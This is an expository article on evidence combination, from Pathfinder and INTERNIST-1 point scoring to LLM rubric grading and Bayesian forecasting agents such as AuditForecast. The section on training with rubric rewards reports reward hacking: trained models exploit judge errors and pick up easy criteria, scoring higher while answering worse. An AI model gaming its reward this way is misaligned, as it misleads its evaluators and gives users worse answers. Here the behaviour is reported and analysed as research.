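| Mean expert rating, 53 cases | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Best diagnosis chosen (of 53) | 47 | 50 |
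| Average cost of errors (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |

Nathwani estimated the network's probabilities at about one every ten seconds. Most of the extra effort went into its structure. He spent more than eight hours checking the independence assumptions of the merged network, a task he called "quite painful."

A pathologist who was not the project's expert entered the findings from 53 referred cases into both versions, and Nathwani again rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. The difference in ratings was very unlikely to be due to chance. Nathwani valued avoiding small risks of death at $20 per micromort. At that value, the network was worth about $6,000 per patient, and the additional 40 hours of work would have paid for themselves after three patients. The $6,000 figure is uncertain because it depends on the handful of cases in which either version chose a worse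 diagnosis, and the difference in cost had about an 8% chance of arising by luck.

Heckerman looked for the cause in the 12 cases where the network was rated more than 1.5 points higher. In only three of them, the pathologist had entered dependent findings that the older version counted as separate evidence. In five, the network did better because building it had produced better probability estimates. For Pathfinder III, Nathwani had to estimate the probability of each colour of cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, in a given disease. The colour depends on the type of cell, so he had to average over cell types mentally. For the network, he estimated the probability of each cell type in the disease, and then of each colour given the disease and the cell type. The volunteers who built small expert systems for McDonnell Douglas had the same trouble when they had to weigh one reading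 without being told the other.

Another case improved because the new version split necrotizing lymphadenitis, an inflammation that kills tissue in the lymph node, into two subtypes. One subtype always shows dead tissue, and the other never shows large numbers of plasma cells, a kind of immune cell. A node with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore can't have either subtype. The two findings are independent within each subtype but not in the disease as a whole. A program that treats the subtypes as one disease and assumes independence keeps the disease on its list, because each finding is possible on its own.

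The comparison was somewhat uneven. The team had tested Pathfinder III on over 300 imagined cases and the network on only about 70, which favoured the older version. But Nathwani had learned more about some findings by the time he gave the network's probabilities, and Heckerman traced two of the improvements to this added knowledge. Nathwani also judged a program built from his own knowledge, so the ratings measure how well each version reproduced what he would conclude from the same findings.

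Heckerman had a practical reason for not judging the two versions against the patients' true diagnoses. When he and his colleagues did so in a separate study, a non-expert's mistakes in reading the slides completely hid the difference between them. If a pathologist misses a finding or reports one that is not there, both versions get the same faulty evidence, and knowing how the findings depend on one another does little to correct it.

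## Weighted points in INTERNIST-1 and in rubric grading

Pathfinder covered one kind of tissue and assumed that each patient had a single disease. In the 1970s, a University of Pittsburgh group led by the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers tried to cover all of internal medicine, where a patient may have several diseases at once. By 1982 their program, INTERNIST-1, had profiles of more than 500 diseases and a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. It added up points for and against each disease and compared the totals, rather than calculating probabilities. Developers now grade LLM answers by adding up points in much the same way.

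### Three numbers for each finding

The program worked from three ratings, which Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, states how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, states how often patients with the disease have the finding. The import, also from 1 to 5, belongs to the finding alone and states how necessary it is to explain it, whatever the diagnosis. The program converted the ratings to points:

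| Rating | Disease explains a finding (evoking strength) | Expected finding is absent (frequency) | Disease leaves a finding unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of chronic alcoholism, dark urine, jaundice, bilirubin in the urine, no appetite, no fever, and a massively enlarged spleen. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, the first five findings have evoking strengths of 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, which add 10 + 4 + 4 + 10 + 1 = 29 points. Fever has a frequency of 4 in this disease, so its absence subtracts 15. The profile does not list an enlarged spleen, and *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives a massively enlarged spleen the highest import, 5, which subtracts 40. The score is −26, and it would be 14 without the spleen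 finding.

INTERNIST-1 considered only the gap between a disease's score and those of its competitors. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. The program accepted the leading disease once it was 90 points ahead, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. It then removed every finding that the accepted disease could explain and started again with the rest. This kept a finding from counting towards a second disease after the first had accounted for it, which MYCIN's rules could not do. But it was also the most common source of error in the program's evaluation, where the program credited a finding to a disease that had not caused it six times.

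That evaluation used 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital's doctors 28, and the specialists who discussed the cases in print 35. Miller and colleagues had excluded 23 other cases because the program's knowledge base lacked one or more of their diagnoses, so it would have done worse on unselected cases.

Three of the five findings that favoured alcoholic hepatitis supplied 18 of the 29 points, and all three reflect an excess of bilirubin, the yellow pigment that the liver normally clears from the blood. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that related findings "count redundantly" and that the program therefore favoured the most common explanation too much. In an invented example, each sign of excess bilirubin has an evoking strength of 3 for a common disease and 1 for a rarer one. One sign puts the common disease 16 points ahead,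 and five signs, the number in their article's sample case, would put it 80 points ahead.

The inflated lead would also change what the program did next. When a rival was 16 points behind, it asked questions that would separate the two diseases, but when the nearest rival was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked for findings that would confirm the leader. Miller and colleagues proposed adding an intermediate state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", which would explain all the signs, so the weight would count only once. This state serves the same purpose as a node for the interview behind the Chernobyl reports.

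### The same knowledge as a Bayesian network

INTERNIST-1's successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on personal computers and kept its point system. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) turned INTERNIST-1's profiles into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT, with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. To convert the frequencies to probabilities, they asked Randolph Miller what range each one stood for and took the midpoint. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives ten times the natural logarithm of the probability that a patient with the disease lacks the finding.

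| Frequency | Points if the finding is absent | Probability of the finding in QMR-DT | 10 × ln(1 − probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2.5% | −0.3 |
| 2 | −4 | 20% | −2.2 |
| 3 | −7 | 50% | −6.9 |
| 4 | −15 | 80% | −16.1 |
| 5 | −30 | 98.5% | −42.0 |

The match is close for frequencies 3 and 4 and rougher elsewhere. The Pittsburgh group did not claim any probabilities, but its penalties behave much like log-probabilities. If the other points are on the same scale, as adding them requires, a lead of 16 points means odds of about 5 to 1, and the 90-point lead needed for a conclusion means about 8,000 to 1. Counting a 16-point fact five times would therefore turn a 16-point lead into an 80-point lead, with odds of about 3,000 to 1.

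Evoking strengths fit this reading less well. An evoking strength is defined as how likely a disease is given the finding, so adding them counts the prior again with each finding, as Pathfinder's worst formula did. Heckerman and Miller's *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base* therefore considers two probabilistic interpretations, one based on the definition and one on how the scoring used the numbers. Heckerman and Shwe describe QMR's scoring as equivalent to MYCIN's combining function.

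Writing the network forced Shwe and colleagues to state their assumptions, and they gave an example where each one fails:

- **Diseases occur independently.** A narrowed aortic valve greatly raises the probability of heart failure. INTERNIST-1 had about 2,600 links between diseases, so here the network was cruder than the original.
- **Findings are independent once the diseases are known.** An overactive parathyroid gland causes both muscle weakness and constipation by raising blood calcium, so a patient with one is more likely to have the other.
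- **Diseases are either present or absent.** Two signs of severe cirrhosis tend to occur together, because each suggests that the cirrhosis is severe.
- **Each disease causes a finding by its own mechanism.** A bone marrow cancer and an overactive parathyroid gland both weaken muscles through raised calcium.
- **Every finding is an effect of disease.** The network treated a history of smoking as a result of a heart attack.

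The network also needed two kinds of probability that the profiles lacked. Prior probabilities came from hospital discharge statistics. Leak probabilities, the chance that a finding occurs without any disease in the network, came from the imports. To convert imports into probabilities, a physician estimated the chance that a serious disease was the cause of each of 44 findings, but the imports explained only 41% of the variation in these estimates.

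In the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared the two programs on 23 teaching cases with one disease each. They also tried Bayes' rule, assuming that each patient had a single disease.

| | QMR (points) | QMR-DT (network) | Single-disease Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 11 | 12 | 13 |
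| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Time per case | 5–20 seconds | 94 minutes on average | 3 seconds on average |

The differences in ranking between the network and each of the others were not statistically significant, but 23 cases were enough to detect only a large difference. Because QMR produced no probabilities, the test compared only rankings, which hold up despite a good deal of double counting. Each case also involved a single disease, so the test could not show the network's main advantage, which is that it lets several diseases together explain the findings.

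### Points for an LLM's answer

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each. People or LLMs write the criteria, an LLM judge decides which ones the answer meets, and a formula adds the weights of those criteria. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a rubric-based test of how well LLMs answer health questions. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

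*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by all the positive points available. If the criteria are worth 10, 7, 3 and −8 points and an answer meets all but the 7-point one, it scores (10 + 3 − 8)/20 = 25%. The benchmark score is the average over conversations, limited to between 0 and 100%.

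Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, applied this method to 610 of the conversations that concern mental health. They graded 20 LLMs with three different judges. The judges ranked the LLMs almost identically but differed in severity. One scored 7.7 percentage points above the overall average and another 4.5 points below it. All three used the same criteria and weights, so their agreement does not show that the weights are right.

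### One quality, several criteria

Suppose someone asks an LLM about a new blood pressure drug, and the rubric has five criteria worth 5 points each. The answer should recommend talking to a doctor or pharmacist, suggest professional advice before any change of dose, refer the user to a medical professional, name the common side effects, and warn against stopping suddenly. Answer A says only "ask your doctor before you change anything" and meets the first three criteria. Answer B names the common side effects and warns against stopping suddenly.

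| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 15/25 = 60% | 10/25 = 40% |
| First three merged into one | 5/15 = 33% | 10/15 = 67% |

The overlap reverses the ranking even though every criterion is reasonable and the judge makes no mistakes. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case about longer hours. An answer that explains both benefits and drawbacks scores lower than a less informative one whose recommendation meets three overlapping criteria.

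Advice on writing rubrics can encourage such overlap. Guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tell writers to test one aspect per criterion and to split most criteria that contain "and". Splitting criteria makes each verdict easier to check, but it gives a quality more weight when the writer divides it into more criteria. MYCIN's developers created the same problem when they encouraged experts to split their rules.

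LLMs that write rubrics sometimes repeat themselves. *ARCO* (2026) shows a rubric of seven identical criteria and another with seven wordings of one theme. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has an LLM write criteria in several roles and deletes exact duplicates, but keeps near-duplicates on the grounds that agreement between roles can signal importance. That is reasonable if the roles are independent, but if one model plays them all, the repetition may only reflect that model's habits.

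Measuring overlap is harder than finding duplicates, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found a correlation of at least 0.45 between every pair of five criteria over 210 attempts, and concludes that the five probably measure two or three underlying factors. Some of that correlation, however, arises because a capable agent does better on everything. Double counting comes from the dependence that remains once the answer's quality is known. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates this by fitting an overall quality to each answer, which accounts for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. The remaining 15% to 27% may understate the overlap, because a large group of overlapping criteria would pull the fitted quality towards itself.

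### Are crude weights good enough?

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for crude weights. He reviewed studies in which people had judged cases as a whole, for example to predict students' grades. Adding up the same facts with equal weights usually predicted the outcome better than the people did. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which facts to consider but poor at combining them. His argument applies only when the facts are relevant and on a common scale, and when it is known whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Equal weights can also predict better than fitted ones when there is too little data to estimate the weights well.

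The choice of weights also matters less when the facts overlap evenly. Suppose five criteria lie on a common scale and every pair has a correlation of 0.45. A total with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then has a correlation of 0.98 with a total that uses equal weights. If the criteria were uncorrelated, the figure would be 0.90. But if the overlap is concentrated in one quality, as in the blood pressure example, it gives that quality a large weight that nobody chose.

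Rubrics have a similar advantage over an LLM's holistic judgment. In *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of e-commerce writing, a judge that scored each answer as a whole agreed with human preferences 78.5% of the time. Combining separate scores with equal weights raised agreement to 82.5%, and weights fitted to human preferences on each task raised it to 89.0% on queries not used for fitting. Fitted weights should beat equal weights here because the benchmark had enough preference data to estimate them for each task.

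Without such data, developers often ask an LLM for the weights. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on six benchmarks, with the same criteria and verdicts throughout. The averages over the six are:

| How the weights were set | Agreement with the preferred answer |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| An LLM assigns all the weights at once | 73.2% |
| Correlated criteria get less weight | 74.7% |
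| An LLM compares the criteria two at a time | 75.7% |

Asking for all the weights at once gained almost nothing. Reducing the weight of correlated criteria helped more and required no judgment of importance. This second method is Yang and colleagues' own, and they chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates its measured gain. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested it with other judges and found a gain of 0.27 points with one judge and no gain with another. It concludes that the choice of criteria matters more than how they are combined.

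Using a rubric with bad criteria can be worse than using no rubric. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), naively generated rubrics cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. Fitted weights may also fail to transfer from one data set to another. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that longer answers tended to be preferred in one data set and rejected in another.

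The common scale is also hard to achieve. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that criteria with equal weights have unequal influence when the judge separates good from bad answers more sharply on some than on others. But rescaling the scores to remove this difference reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set, because dividing by a small gap between the scores for good and bad answers magnified the judge's errors. They defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so their result cannot show whether equal weights are the right ones.

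### When a model trains on the sum

In Dawes's cases, the formula did not affect the outcomes, and patients did not choose their symptoms to raise an INTERNIST-1 score. In reinforcement learning, however, developers use the rubric score as a reward and train the LLM to produce answers that score higher. If three criteria cover the same quality, training rewards that quality three times.

When points are summed, an answer that misses a critical criterion can also recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer that gives the wrong capital of France outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

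Some of the exploitation comes from the judge's mistakes. To measure this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with the training judge and a stronger one, and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. A better judge does not solve the whole problem, because a rubric can leave out things that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%.

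Training on a crude sum can still improve a model. When Yang and colleagues trained a small LLM with equal weights, its length-adjusted win rate on a general test of helpfulness rose from 16.7% to 19.1%. With weights from their pairwise comparisons, it reached 23.5%.

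## Forecasting agents that multiply likelihood ratios

Forecasting is a good test of whether an LLM's numbers and a formula work well together, because a forecast can later be checked against whether the event happened, while a rubric score has no true value to check it against. A forecasting agent is an LLM that searches the web, runs calculations and then gives the probability of a future event, such as Apple's shares closing above $300 on a certain day. Many of the test questions come from prediction markets like Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

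In 2026, two projects applied Bayes' rule to numbers an LLM gave and compared the results with the LLM's own forecasts. In AuditForecast, built at Pennsylvania State University, the agents that multiplied likelihood ratios made better forecasts. In an experiment by Kevin Murphy of the University of British Columbia, the LLM did better when it revised its probability without a formula.

### The argument for Bayes' rule

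Most decision systems built on LLMs ask the model for the probability of a conclusion given the evidence. In *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*, Amin (2026) argues that these systems should instead ask how probable the evidence is under each possible conclusion, then apply Bayes' rule with a prior the designer chooses explicitly.

One reason is that an LLM's answer contains a prior that nobody chose. Suppose an LLM reads a résumé and gives an 80% chance that the applicant is qualified. If it has absorbed from online discussions that about half of all applicants are qualified, its answer amounts to a likelihood ratio of 4. Amin cites recruiting data in which only 5% to 10% of applicants for software jobs are qualified. With a prior of 5%, a likelihood ratio of 4 gives a 17% chance that the applicant is qualified. MYCIN's experts sometimes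 gave answers that included a prior too, and Heckerman's remedy was to have them start from 50%. An LLM's starting point is unknown, and the 50% in Amin's example is a guess.

The other reason is that evidence can arrive in stages, as when the employer reads a résumé and then holds a telephone interview. Amin proves that a program cannot work out the new probability from the old one and the interview alone. It also needs the probability of such an interview for a qualified and for an unqualified applicant, given the résumé. Otherwise it will double count any information the résumé and interview share. The proof does not show that an LLM would give a worse answer if someone asked it again with both documents. But the employer cannot use that method to decide beforehand whether the interview is worth its cost. In Amin's example, a telephone interview costs $150, a wasted on-site interview $2,500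 and a bad hire $40,000. A program with likelihoods can calculate how each possible result of the telephone interview would change the decision, and therefore how much the interview is worth.

Amin tested the approach on 1,000 résumés with five LLMs and reports costs 34% lower than with the best single LLM. The new system also pooled the five models and took the costs of errors into account. Amin attributes 51% of the saving to pooling, 43% to updating in stages and 20% to seeking more information when the models disagreed. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the effects overlap, and none measures the effect of Bayes' rule alone.

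Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving the LLMs as they are and using Bayes' rule in the program that manages them, which decides which tool to call, when to stop and when to ask a human. They cite tests in which LLMs' predictions broke rules that any consistent Bayesian reasoner would satisfy. They therefore want the managing program to keep its own probability for whatever matters to the decision, such as whether a coding assistant's code will pass its tests. The program would update this probability after each message from a reviewing agent or a safety checker.

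The ratios would come from records of past messages and outcomes, much as de Dombal's program in Leeds took its probabilities from earlier patients. The program should treat an agent's stated confidence as a noisy reading and calibrate it against actual outcomes. For a system failure with three possible causes, Papamarkou and colleagues update the probability of each cause using the probability of the message given that cause. This avoids PROSPECTOR's mistake of also assuming that evidence is independent given all the alternatives taken together.

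Their paper contains no experiment. They describe their designs as starting points and concede that there is little evidence that agents managed by prompts alone perform worse for lack of a formula. They also warn that several calls to one model share its prompts and errors, so multiplying the ratios can make the program overconfident. They suggest tempering as one remedy.

### Tempering

Tempering evidence means multiplying every log-likelihood ratio by a factor α, usually below 1, which is the same as raising each likelihood ratio to the power α. For the patient whose file listed one positive result three times, α = 1/3 shrinks each ratio of 4 to about 1.59. Their product is then 4 instead of 64, which gives the correct posterior of 50%.

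When evidence only partly overlaps, Clemen and Winkler's formula gives the factor α. Three readings with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones, so α should be 0.5. Ten such readings count as only about 1.8, so α should be 0.18. Because the right factor depends on the number of readings, a single factor for all cases will shrink the evidence too much in some and too little in others.

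Tempering also cannot change whether the combined evidence favors illness. For the patient who started at even odds and whose file also held two independent negative results, α = 1/3 lowers the probability of illness from 80% to 61%. The correct figure is 20%, but no positive α gives less than 50%, because tempering raises every ratio to the same power.

Papamarkou and colleagues propose a separate factor for each source, which could solve this. Each factor would depend on how accurately the source predicted past outcomes. This would identify unreliable sources, but it would treat two accurate sources that copy each other as if they were independent. Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest separate adjustments for dependence, and they list how best to make them as an open research problem.

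### How AuditForecast builds a forecast

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, designed AuditForecast because they found that forecasting agents tend to collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a probability that nobody can trace. An AuditForecast agent first calculates a base probability, using a standard quantitative model if one fits the question. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out and gives each one an odds multiplier, which serves as a likelihood ratio. It multiplies the base odds by these multipliers to get its forecast.

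Before using a factor, the agent runs a scope check to see whether the base probability already includes it, because using it again would count the same information twice. The agent also runs an independence check to see whether two factors have the same root cause, in which case it must merge them or drop one. The independence check follows Shortliffe's principle that dependent evidence belongs in a single rule. MYCIN's developers had to foresee overlaps for every future patient, whereas the LLM looks for them in the evidence on one question.

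Cao and colleagues show how it forecast whether Apple would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The share price was $296.71. Assuming that the price had no tendency to rise or fall and that a typical daily move was 1.53%, the agent calculated a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. It then added three factors:

| Factor | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|
| Futures on the main stock indices had fallen overnight | 0.85 |
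| Apple had passed $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once | 0.78 |
| Strong earnings and a $100 billion share buyback | 1.12 |

The final odds are 0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229, a probability of 19%. Apple closed below $300. Three agents designed for long research tasks had given 75%, 45% and 43%. One example shows little about accuracy. The 19% came mostly from the base probability, which the three factors together changed by only five points.

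### Accuracy against the plain agent and the market

Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, all of them still open when the agents answered. They compared it with the same LLM in an ordinary search-and-reason loop, and with the market price at the time of the forecast. The Brier scores were:

| Model and market | LLM without AuditForecast | Market price | AuditForecast |
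|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

AuditForecast improved every model on both markets and on a smaller benchmark called FutureX. It beat the market price with all three models on Polymarket, but only with GPT-5.4 on Kalshi. The two GPT models each answered 831 questions across the three sources, but these are not 831 independent tests, because many concerned share prices on the same few days. On 22 April, for instance, news of a ceasefire with Iran lifted the whole stock market, and a single event like that can make many forecasts right or wrong at once.

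Most of the improvement seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a price would pass a threshold, GPT-5.4's base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors lowered the score to 0.0938. Two AI models built to forecast from past prices scored about 0.124 on the same questions. In sports, where no such price model exists, AuditForecast made a negligible improvement on Polymarket, from 0.2538 to 0.2517, and both scores are slightly worse than always answering 50%.

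Cao and colleagues also asked the LLM to list its evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights however it liked. It almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted points, as INTERNIST-1 did with its ratings. On 149 questions, AuditForecast scored better than this method on both markets, for example 0.1151 against 0.1241 on Polymarket with GPT-5.4, which supports this reading. The point score was as explicit as AuditForecast's formula, but there was no justification for starting from 50%.

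### What 37 events can show

To learn which parts of the system matter, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Base probability only | 0.0802 |
| Factors add or subtract probability instead of multiplying odds | 0.0807 |
| LLM combines the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
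| No independence check | 0.0824 |

The versions rank in the order a supporter of the formula would predict, but the differences are tiny, and 37 events are too few to establish them. Combining the factors in prose, or leaving out either check, gave worse forecasts than ignoring the factors. The gap between the full system and the version without the independence check is 0.006. A single event that did not happen would produce that whole gap if the full system had given it 20% and the other version 51%.

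The system's randomness also matters. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on the same questions, its forecasts had an average standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. By a rough calculation, that is enough to make two runs of an identical system differ by about 0.005 over 37 events. The table also compares every alternative with the same full version, so a lucky run of that version would make them all look worse.

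There is more direct evidence that the independence check works. In 43% of the events, which would be 16 of the 37, the agent merged factors with a common cause. For those events, the system kept an average of 1.12 factors with the check and 2.62 without it. The average shift in log-odds away from the base probability was 0.153 with the check and 0.244 without it, which would move a 50% forecast to about 54% and 56%, respectively. The Brier score was 0.088 with the check and 0.104 without it. Without the check, the extra factors inflated the evidence, but only a little, because each multiplier was close to 1.

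The check reduced double counting but did not eliminate it. Two stronger LLMs looked for factors that shared an underlying driver, and both put the rate of double counting at 12.7% without the check. With the check, one found 5.8% and the other 8.7%. The agent that invents the factors also decides whether they overlap, so it will probably miss connections that it did not notice when it wrote them.

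### Overstated factors

After the share-price questions had resolved, Cao and colleagues had an LLM reconstruct what had happened and grade the agent's factors. The LLM rated 73% of the multipliers as pointing in the right direction and 66% as reasonable in size. When the size was unreasonable, the agent overstated the factor's effect much more often than it understated it.

Hindsight makes such grades unreliable for single factors. If news truly makes a rise 1.5 times as likely as a fall, the price will still fall in two cases out of five, and a judge who knows that it fell may call the multiplier wrong or too strong. The multipliers were also somewhat unstable. When the agent described the same factor in different words in different runs, GPT-5.4 was consistent in 86% of cases about whether the factor counted for or against the event.

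Overstatement and double counting both push a forecast too far from its starting point. The independence check addresses only double counting, and AuditForecast applies no tempering, so overstated multipliers enter the product unreduced.

### An agent that revises its own probability

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, although Murphy says it does not carry out Bayesian inference. At each of up to ten steps, the agent can search the web, read a page or fetch data, and it then rewrites a short structured note with a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The LLM chooses the new probability itself. Murphy runs the agent five times on each question and averages the results.

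One run shows how this differs from a formula. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The agent began at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search, since most attempts to rename places fail. After finding the order and a change on Google Maps, it rose to 65%, a likelihood ratio of about 35. It stayed there for several searches, then dropped to 28% in the last step, a ratio of about 0.2. No new search result prompted the drop. The agent had combined two facts it already had, which suggested that the site used fixed images that editors seldom replace. The site did not change the name.

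In strict Bayesian updating, a step with no new evidence has a ratio of 1, so the probability would have stayed at 65%. A formula that weighs each finding once, when it arrives, leaves no way to reinterpret it later. Clancey had made a similar complaint about MYCIN's rules. The freedom to reinterpret does not always help. The five runs on this question averaged 57%, because the other four missed the point about fixed images.

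Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which turns the average Brier score into a number from 0 to 100 where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50. AuditForecast's score of 0.1225 on Polymarket converts to an index of 65, though scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. The agent, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.3 on 400 past questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. A baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies but no LLM scored 69.9. The structured note raised the index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4.

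### Typicality ratings and Bayes' rule

Murphy then tested the approach that Amin and Papamarkou and colleagues had recommended. The test replayed the same sequence of search results for every method, so the methods differed only in how they turned the results into a probability.

An LLM cannot give a meaningful probability for several pages of text. Murphy therefore adapted a rating method from Amin. For each search result, the program asked Gemini 3 Flash to assume that the answer to the question was yes and to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be. It then asked again, assuming that the answer was no. The log-likelihood ratio was

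ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

where the 0.5 prevents a rating of 0 from settling the question. Ratings of 8 and 5 give a ratio of 8.5/5.5, or 1.55. The largest possible ratio, from ratings of 10 and 0, is 21. The program added up the logarithms, multiplied the total by a tempering factor and added the result to the prior log-odds.

Five search results that each have ratings of 7 and 5 would raise a prior of 50% to 82% without tempering, and to 63% with a tempering factor of 0.35.

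These ratings are only a substitute for likelihoods, as Murphy acknowledges. A leaked document might be very unlikely whether the answer is yes or no, and still be a hundred times more probable under one answer than the other. If the LLM rates it 0 in both cases, the document has no effect on the forecast.

Murphy tried eight versions on 80 questions with 154 separate outcomes. They differed in what the LLM saw when it rated a result, and in whether it read the full text, about 7,600 characters on average, or a summary of about 800. For each version, Murphy tried a range of tempering factors and reported the one that worked best. The table shows the main results:

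| Method | Best tempering factor | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| LLM revises its own probability | none | 70.38 |
| Ratings of summaries, with the agent's notes and all earlier summaries in view | 0.35 | 65.73 |
| Ratings of summaries, with all earlier summaries in view | 0.20 | 65.18 |
| Ratings of full results, with the agent's notes in view | 0.35 | 64.93 |
| Ratings of full results, with nothing else in view | 0.05 | 63.11 |
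| Ratings of full results, with all earlier results in view | 0 | 63.08 |
| Prior only (market price, or 50% if there was none) | 0 | 63.08 |

The LLM's own updates had a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.117 for the best explicit use of Bayes' rule and 0.136 for the prior. With the same evidence, the best explicit version thus improved on the prior by about two-fifths as much as the LLM did. The LLM's probabilities were also better calibrated, differing from actual frequencies by an average of 8.3 percentage points, against 10.3 for the best explicit version.

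Murphy also tried asking for the log-likelihood ratio directly, in a single question. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, and every version that used them did worse. Tempering can reduce an inflated ratio, but it can't correct the sign.

### Why the best factors were so low

Every best factor was between 0 and 0.35, so the formula worked best when it discarded at least 65% of the weight of the evidence. An obvious explanation is that the search results were not independent, since news sites repeat one another and each new search may return the same stories.

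Overstated evidence would have the same effect. Suppose one file contains three copies of a result with a true likelihood ratio of 4, and another contains a single result with a true ratio of 4 that an overconfident expert rates at 64. Both give a product of 64, and multiplying its logarithm by 1/3 corrects both. We therefore can't tell from the best factor which fault it is correcting. Random errors in the ratings also lower the best factor, which would be 0 if the ratings contained no information.

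Murphy's versions help separate these explanations. In four of the eight, the LLM saw all the earlier results or their summaries and was told to judge only what the new result added. That is the exact form of Bayes' rule for dependent evidence, so with accurate ratings these versions would have needed no tempering, which means a factor of 1. Their best tempering factors were 0, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.35. Either the LLM did not follow the instruction or its ratings were too strong or too noisy for other reasons. Inflated ratings are plausibly part of the explanation, since Cao and colleagues found that their agent overstated its likelihood ratios.

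Murphy chose each factor on the same 80 questions used for scoring. This favours the explicit versions, since a factor fitted to other questions would usually do a little worse. They still lost, so the tuning cannot explain the LLM's lead. Tuning on the scored questions also means that no version could score below 63.08, because a factor of 0 returns the prior. The 63.11 for ratings with nothing else in view is therefore practically the lowest score possible.

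The small sample of 80 questions is a more serious limit. When Murphy hid the agent's notes from the LLM and kept the factor at 0.35, the Brier score rose by 0.006, but the 95% interval ran from −0.012 to 0.029. The differences among the explicit versions are therefore unreliable. The LLM's lead of 0.030 over the best of them is larger, but it is also imprecise.

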